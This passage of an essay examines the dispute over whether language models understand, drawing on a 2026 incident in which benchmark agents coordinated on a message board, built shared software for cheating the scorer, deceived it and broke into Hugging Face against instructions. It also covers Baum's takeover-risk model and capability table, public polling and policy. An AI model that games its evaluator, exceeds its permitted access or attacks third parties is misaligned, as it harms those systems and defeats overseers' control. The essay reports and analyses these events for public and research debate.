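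In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport makes the related argument that a chatbot's model can't want or plan anything, because the same unchanging parameters produce every word of its response, although the model may encode an impressive amount of understanding. But an agent's context changes, and even after their runs ended, the message board preserved what agents had learned. A system can therefore pursue something for days even though its parameters are fixed. Newport's claim about planning is also too strong, since Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it.

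The rhyme experiment also bears on Seymour's distinction, because the planned ending was a real cause of the words before it. This doesn't show that the July agents had goals of that kind. Testing that would require similar experiments on the research model, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't even send it a question.

People who warn about AI care more about what the agents did than whether they wanted to do it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". Two days before Seymour's article, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

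### Predicting and steering

Those who expect advanced AI to be dangerous already had an account of intelligence that doesn't mention consciousness. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe intelligence as predicting and steering. Predicting means working out what one will observe before observing it, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver on the way to the airport predicts what the other cars will do and steers by picking streets that lead there. A chess program predicts its opponent's replies and steers by choosing moves that lead to checkmate, and it can win whether or not it feels any desire to.

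Two systems that predict well will tend to agree, because they are predicting the same world, but they may steer towards different outcomes, so better predictions don't guarantee good aims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks rewards it for getting past obstacles, and so makes it behave as though it wanted things. Engineers can't choose what it ends up wanting, because they adjust its parameters until it performs well and don't write its aims into it. A system far better than people at predicting and steering would achieve its aims, and most of the aims it might have would leave no room for people. The book concludes that if anyone builds such a system with current methods, everyone will die.

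Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, objected that the book's case lacks evidence. They argued that it relies on stories and analogies, and that its central prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, so hardly anything people observe today could count against it. Their company would suffer if governments followed the book's advice, but that doesn't answer the objection.

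The Hugging Face incident supplies some of the missing evidence. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved at the time of the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the argument that rewarding success produces systems that push past obstacles, including prohibitions.

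The incident is much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT. A tendency that depends so much on the setting doesn't look like a fixed drive. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a more capable system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. That is possible, but if good behaviour can never count as evidence of good aims, Barnett and his co-authors are right that the theory is very hard to test.

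### Danger from systems that want nothing

Some critics accept that the danger is serious but deny that it comes from intelligence. Nolan Higdon, a media scholar, wrote in Random Lengths News that fear of a superintelligence is "far too friendly to AI". He thinks the danger is that people hand important decisions to systems that aren't intelligent at all. His example is a con artist who spread the claim across the internet that he played for the San Francisco 49ers. When people checked with a search engine, its AI confirmed the claim.

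This applies the warning of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to systems that make decisions as well as produce text. The warning fits the con artist better than the break-in. Higdon attributes the break-in to the agents' inability to follow basic instructions, but they discussed the instruction at length and went to great trouble to get around it. A less capable system would have failed its task without breaking into Hugging Face.

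Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* still denies that the agents had aims of their own, but treats them as extremely capable. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and its test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. It argues that the agents were obedient, since they stuck to absurd tasks when real agents would have tried to get free. Some did refuse, but copies of the same model refused in some runs and joined in others, which the article attributes to chance.

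The article nevertheless calls the agents an extremely dangerous instrument. It compares them to Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI, which is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole Earth doing so. Bostrom's AI is dangerous because it never questions its goal, so lacking agency in this sense does not make a system safe. The article also says that responsibility stays with the people who set the goals and the conditions, as Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had argued in 2023.

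Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, compare language models to the singers behind the Homeric epics, who rebuilt their songs at each performance from stock characters and situations rather than memorising them. A language model compresses a far larger stock, including practical knowledge, and an agent can act it out in the world. They reject both the idea that AI is a god and the idea that it is a "mechanical bird". Their account resembles janus's simulators. It would help explain why the agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", since such phrases are common in stories, though an agent that is only playing a conspirator can still steal real passwords.

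### What a takeover would require

The harm at Hugging Face was limited, and extinction is a different matter. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined in 2024 whether a language model could take over the world. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, drew six capabilities from earlier writing on the subject, C1 to C6, and added dangerous goals as C7. He expressed the risk as

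R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7)

P_T is the probability that the system can take over, and P_K is the probability that it would do so, with catastrophic results, if it could. The table compares his findings about 2024 models with the July incident.

| Capability | Models of 2024, according to Baum | Agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Possible in narrow areas | Pooled work and computing across separate runs |
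| Planning against opposition | Poor even on simple tasks | Divided up work over several days, but often got in each other's way |
| Manipulating people | Some ability to deceive | Put pressure on other agents and aimed most of their deception at the scorer |
| Hacking | A useful tool for human attackers | Carried out an attack that nobody had ordered |
| Developing technology | A tool for human scientists | Built shared software for cheating and communication |
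| Earning money or running the economy | Limited | No evidence either way |

Baum thought the probability that the models of his time could take over was low, perhaps very low. He considered planning arguably the most important capability, and saw a wide gap between models helping a human hacker and running an operation themselves. By July 2026 agents had closed much of that gap. He had recommended that governments watch for changes in these capabilities and act more forcefully if warning signs appeared, and the incident is a fairly clear warning sign.

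The agents were still far from overpowering anyone. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs once it noticed what was happening. The agents had also benefited from missing safeguards. But eight days passed between the main attack and OpenAI's alert, and Notes from the Circus says the company needed four days to finish shutting down the runs and later found it had missed one.

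There is also little evidence that the agents had lasting goals. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after all the main coordinators' runs had ended and the attack had revealed little of use about the scorer. Nothing suggests that those agents tried to keep themselves running, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. But the group's projects could outlast any one agent, because new agents read the message board and took up the work. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour, so their report can't settle P_K.

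Baum also considered whether language models would be safe if they lacked understanding. A model that recognises patterns in text but has no grasp of the world might never think of escaping its limits to gain resources, which would lower P_K. But such a model would probably be unable to take over in the first place, which would lower P_T. If a model did grasp the world, its goals might be dangerous. So the claim that models lack understanding does count against a takeover if it means that they have no working picture of their situation.

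The July agents had such a picture, which included other agents, the time they had left and the scorer, although they were badly wrong about the scorer. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a critic can still say that the agents understood none of this, because they had learned mainly from text. But the agents didn't need understanding in that sense to break into Hugging Face, and their lack of it is no reason to lower either of Baum's probabilities.

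## 2025 and 2026: the dispute in public opinion and government

Critics and those who warn that advanced AI will be dangerous agree that a chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token, and both argue from that premise. Most Americans believe chatbots work some other way.

### What people think a chatbot does

In an August 2025 poll, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt. They weighted the sample to match the national population. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

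| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% the database. Respondents did somewhat better on how the systems learn to write. The right answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, got 39%, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules. Only about half knew that "hallucination" means making things up, and 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind.

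The mechanism claim would be useful to the 45%, because somebody who thinks an answer comes from a database has a reason to trust it. People usually check what goes into a database. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of 2,002 adults, found that between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted what language models told them about health, legal matters, elections, public services and climate change. Some chatbots now search the web before answering, so "looking up" is less wrong than it was in 2022, but the chatbot still composes the answer.

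### How worried people are

Americans were uneasy about AI before the risk of human extinction from it returned to the headlines in September 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, of whom 49% used chatbots and 40% expected AI to make society worse. The survey also found that 67% doubted the government's ability to regulate AI and 59% did not trust AI companies to oversee it.

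Several pollsters then asked about the dangers of AI in September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey that the research firm Public First ran for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes one by Reuters and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a third.

| Poll of US adults | Danger | What to do |
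|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13 to 15 September (2,064 people) | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity 17%, significant risk 20%, moderate risk 26% | Pause development 48%, continue 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September (1,277 people) | AI is having a negative impact on society 39%, positive 11% | A slowdown would be good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival 38%, somewhat concerned 35% | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

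Poll results depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes 26 points from people who see a "moderate" risk. Nearly half of respondents chose a pause when the main alternative was to carry on, but only 30% wanted to stop when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

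People also worry more when a pollster brings the subject up. M. F. Robbins, a British sceptic, points out in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (2026) that AI had never featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which lets Britons name the country's problems without prompting. So "73% concerned" shouldn't be read as 73% who worry a great deal. In the British survey, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both.

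### Whether the two beliefs go together

If the autocomplete description reassures people, those who know that chatbots predict words should be less afraid of AI. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. Mishra compared the answers only with factors such as education, age and AI use, but the Searchlight data are public and cover attitudes to AI, so someone could look for a link.

In Quinnipiac's survey, 25% were not so concerned or not at all concerned about human survival, close to the 28% who had chosen "guessing what words should come next" in a separate poll a year earlier. Because the polls were separate, we can't tell from them how much the two groups overlap, if at all.

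The closest evidence comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The survey asked whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, then described "superhuman AI" and asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it. Among respondents who credited AI with the most abilities, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason, compared with 65% of the middle group and 48% of those who credited it with the fewest.

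Knowing more about AI appears to make people more afraid of it, but the score partly measures whether people already accept the warners' account of the models. The abilities on the list included deceiving humans and acting to avoid a shutdown, and the correct answer was that AI can already do both. A respondent who thinks of a chatbot as autocomplete would probably say that it can't deceive anyone, and would lose a point for it. The results also differ when people estimate their own knowledge. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of those with low scores.

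*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey covering seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI and people who saw it as a high risk were both more likely to support regulation, while political ideology made no difference. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another academic survey, asked about a belief closer to the claim that AI understands. In it, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Many people therefore connect danger with an inner life, and telling them that a chatbot has none may reassure them, whether or not the reassurance is justified.

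### What each view asks governments to do

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in the 1950s to tie together several research problems and appeal to a funder, and people now apply it to protein prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots. Bender argues that grouping these systems makes them look like a single thing that learns flexibly, when each is built for its own purpose. On this view, it is unclear what a law about "AI" would cover, and legislators should ask what a particular system does and to whom. In *The AI Con* (2025), written for general readers, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna favour action on labour, data and harms that are already happening.

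Bender's history is sound, but her description of the systems as purpose-built fits a chess program better than the newest language models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule for chatbots and a rule for hacking tools would both have to cover it.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that the models are capable but expect them to change society slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to rebuild their work around a new tool. They agree with neither the ceiling claim nor the warners' view. They favour making society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it, and are wary of restricting powerful models to a few trusted firms because that would concentrate power.

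Warners want limits on the training of the most powerful models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that companies can't stop by themselves. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments would remove that excuse. The proposal claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat, but its main survey evidence is weaker. In 2023, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

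The choice between resilience and limits depends mainly on whether society could recover from the worst plausible accident. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, and a government that learns from the attack can prevent the next one, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Whether the system that caused the damage predicts tokens has almost no bearing on that choice. Some policies suit all three camps. Independent testing before release, for instance, would help people worried about discrimination as well as those worried about a takeover.

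### From "the doomers were wrong" to a call to slow down

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the predictions of doom had been wrong. He argued that people who made them had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the top companies' models were performing at similar levels.

Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead. But his argument addresses one account of how a catastrophe would begin, and it doesn't depend on any of the four claims about autocomplete. Competition among closely matched companies can also be dangerous, since each has a reason not to slow down.

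Jacob Coxon made that complaint in early September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic. *Prospect* quotes the 27-year-old researcher as saying that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

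On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman and Musk agreed that the pace needed managing. Three days later, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined the same forum in Washington. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said there that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". He had already proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted the United States to lead the race.

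Trump adopted the word in late September, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that he now preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that whoever won it would win. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes the speech as an example of how language distorts policy. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The next day Quinnipiac published its finding that 86% of Americans supported *requiring* AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

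### The "sceptics box"

Critics complained about who got to speak that month. The British magazine Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political scramble, even though his warning was years old. It said the press assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and it quoted Bender's objection that critical voices are either ignored or relegated to the "sceptics box". Bender proposes consulting people with many kinds of expertise.

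She is right to distinguish between kinds of knowledge. Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed and how the companies behaved. He had no special knowledge of the probability of extinction, which also depends on politics, biology and the behaviour of systems that nobody has built, so a linguist or a historian of technology can reasonably contest his forecast. When Hinton endorsed a figure above 10%, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." It would have been more useful to ask how he arrived at it.

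Still, one interview and a run of headlines can't establish how often the press left critics out. That would take a count of who appeared where, and Prospect's article gave the critics a long hearing. Labelling critics "sceptics" is also unfair because it treats people with different views as one camp, a problem Prospect only partly avoids. The article accepts that AI could disrupt essential internet services and might even help somebody make a bioweapon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the capability but dispute the speed. Neither position resembles the claim that the models can do nothing new.

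Prospect also mocks the computer scientist Stuart Russell for saying that people, when they speak, are "just next-word predictors too", and remarks that this will be news to linguists. It would be if Russell were offering a complete theory of speech, but he, like Scott Alexander, was answering the argument that a system that predicts words can't think.

### Metaphors and the law

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that terms such as "neural network", "hallucination" and "rogue" distort how people understand software and derail legal frameworks. A hallucination is a false perception, so the word implies that the model normally perceives the truth. Sinha holds that a model has no concept of truth and performs the same operation whether its output is true or false. He wants lawmakers to treat AI the way the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats privacy, as a family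 of overlapping problems with no single essence.

The point about "hallucination" is fair. The claim about one operation is true of the last step, where the network turns its scores into probabilities, but not of everything before it. Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a guess need not involve such steps.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested Sinha's claim about the public directly and found little support for it. Americans in the study read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of them read articles with human-like wording, such as a statement that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read the same articles in plain wording, with "the mechanisms behind them" in place of that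 phrase. Before and after reading, they answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

The researchers compared the two explanations of the results with a Bayes factor:

BF = P(data if the wording matters) / P(data if it doesn't)

Values well above 1 favour an effect, and values well below 1 favour none. With both technologies pooled, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and one was inconclusive. The readers had one short session, so years of exposure might still matter, and the study didn't involve the people who draft laws. But the results make it hard to argue that changing a few verbs would greatly change public opinion.

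*From tools to thieves* (2025) found that people who pictured AI as a "brain" or a "god" trusted it more and were more willing to use it, while those who pictured it as a "thief" were warier. These are correlations, and the metaphors explained only two or three additional percentage points of the variation in people's answers. The results suggest that grand language about AI may attract people at least as much as it frightens them.

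In Britain, a group of peers, MPs and a bishop, working with the campaign group ControlAI, wrote to the prime minister to ask for a ban on creating superintelligence. Robbins objects that the word has no operable meaning, so the proposed bill also covers "precursor" technologies. These include any resource that people may reasonably expect to be used in developing superintelligence or to "materially assist" it. Robbins thinks this could arguably include the chip in a phone. That seems unlikely, because nobody reasonably expects a phone to help build a superintelligence. But a company ordering ten thousand chips couldn't tell from that wording whether it was breaking the law, and the bill's penalties run up to life in prison. SB 1047 had avoided this problem by counting arithmetic operations and listing specific harms.

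The word "superintelligence" seems to have had little influence on Trump's policy, since he uses it to argue for winning, while people who warn about the technology use it to argue for stopping.

### The charge that "autocomplete" lulls the public

Hinton and others fear that the critics' description makes people dismiss a real danger. The September polls give little evidence of this among the public at large. Nearly three-quarters of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, and in 2025 only about a quarter had chosen the critics' description.

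*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the message itself. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

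The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, from 2.40 in the other groups combined. People who had seen no video already rated emotional capacities low and cognitive capacities fairly high, and the machine video's explanation of the mechanism didn't change those ratings. Its viewers did feel more positive about language models, at 4.98 out of 7 compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. That is some evidence for the warners, since the explanation apparently put people at ease, but the researchers asked about overall feelings, not about catastrophe.

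In a second experiment, in August 2025, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which sometimes contradicted itself. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on the contradictory answers, a benefit that critics would expect. Chen and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep users vigilant.

Sacks and Trump gave competition as their reason, and their public statements don't rest on the claim that a chatbot is "only autocomplete", though another politician may have dismissed the danger on that ground. The slogan more plausibly influenced essayists and their readers, and Kelsey Piper placed its influence there when she called it highbrow misinformation. But the highest scorers in Bryson Gillette's survey, a slight majority of whom had been to college, were the most worried group.

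### The charge that "superintelligence" captures policy

The opposite charge is that talk of superintelligence gives the companies authority over the rules, or draws attention away from harms that nobody disputes. A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology publication, argues a version of this while granting that the risks deserve investigation. The columnist warns that companies that promise extraordinary capabilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on their own regulation. They can also shape regulation without writing every rule, the columnist adds, by influencing which risks get attention.

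Warnings can change minds. Alongside their study of wording, Hou and colleagues had 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The first result is more secure because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading, whereas the questions on testing differed. The result for loss of control, the warners' central fear, was inconclusive.

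In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts' views changed only slightly after they read arguments for AI safety, too little to support a firm conclusion. Critics could say that the arguments work best on people who know least about AI, while those who expect advanced AI to be dangerous could say that the experts had heard the arguments before.

The warnings persuaded people, but public opinion suggests that they didn't lead to capture, which would mean giving the companies power they would otherwise lack. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing it (33%), although rogue agents had been in the news for weeks. Older concerns also persisted. An Associated Press poll found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely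 or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. This agrees with the experiments in which alarming headlines didn't crowd out other worries.

Robbins thinks "rich American AI lobbyists" drive the British politicians who signed the letter, and he names a billionaire who funds ControlAI. The funding is on record, and voters should know about it. Robbins infers from the lack of public demand that the funding changed politicians' minds, but politicians can also take up a cause before their constituents do because the argument convinced them.

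ITWeb's columnist compares the AI companies to tobacco firms, whose own documents exposed their efforts to weaken public health measures, and to an oil company whose public statements contradicted its internal climate projections. The comparison fits badly because those firms played down the harm their products did, while Amodei and Hubinger were playing up the harm AI could do. It would fit a company that publicly warned of extinction while privately lobbying against binding rules, which is close to what OpenAI did over the European Union's AI Act.

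The accord of 29 September is the strongest evidence for the critics. After a month of warnings from inside the industry, the companies promised to police themselves and President Trump described their product as the prize in a world race, as a theory of regulatory capture would predict. But Trump already favoured fast development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so a voluntary agreement was likely even without the warnings. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing who drafted the accord and what the companies asked for.
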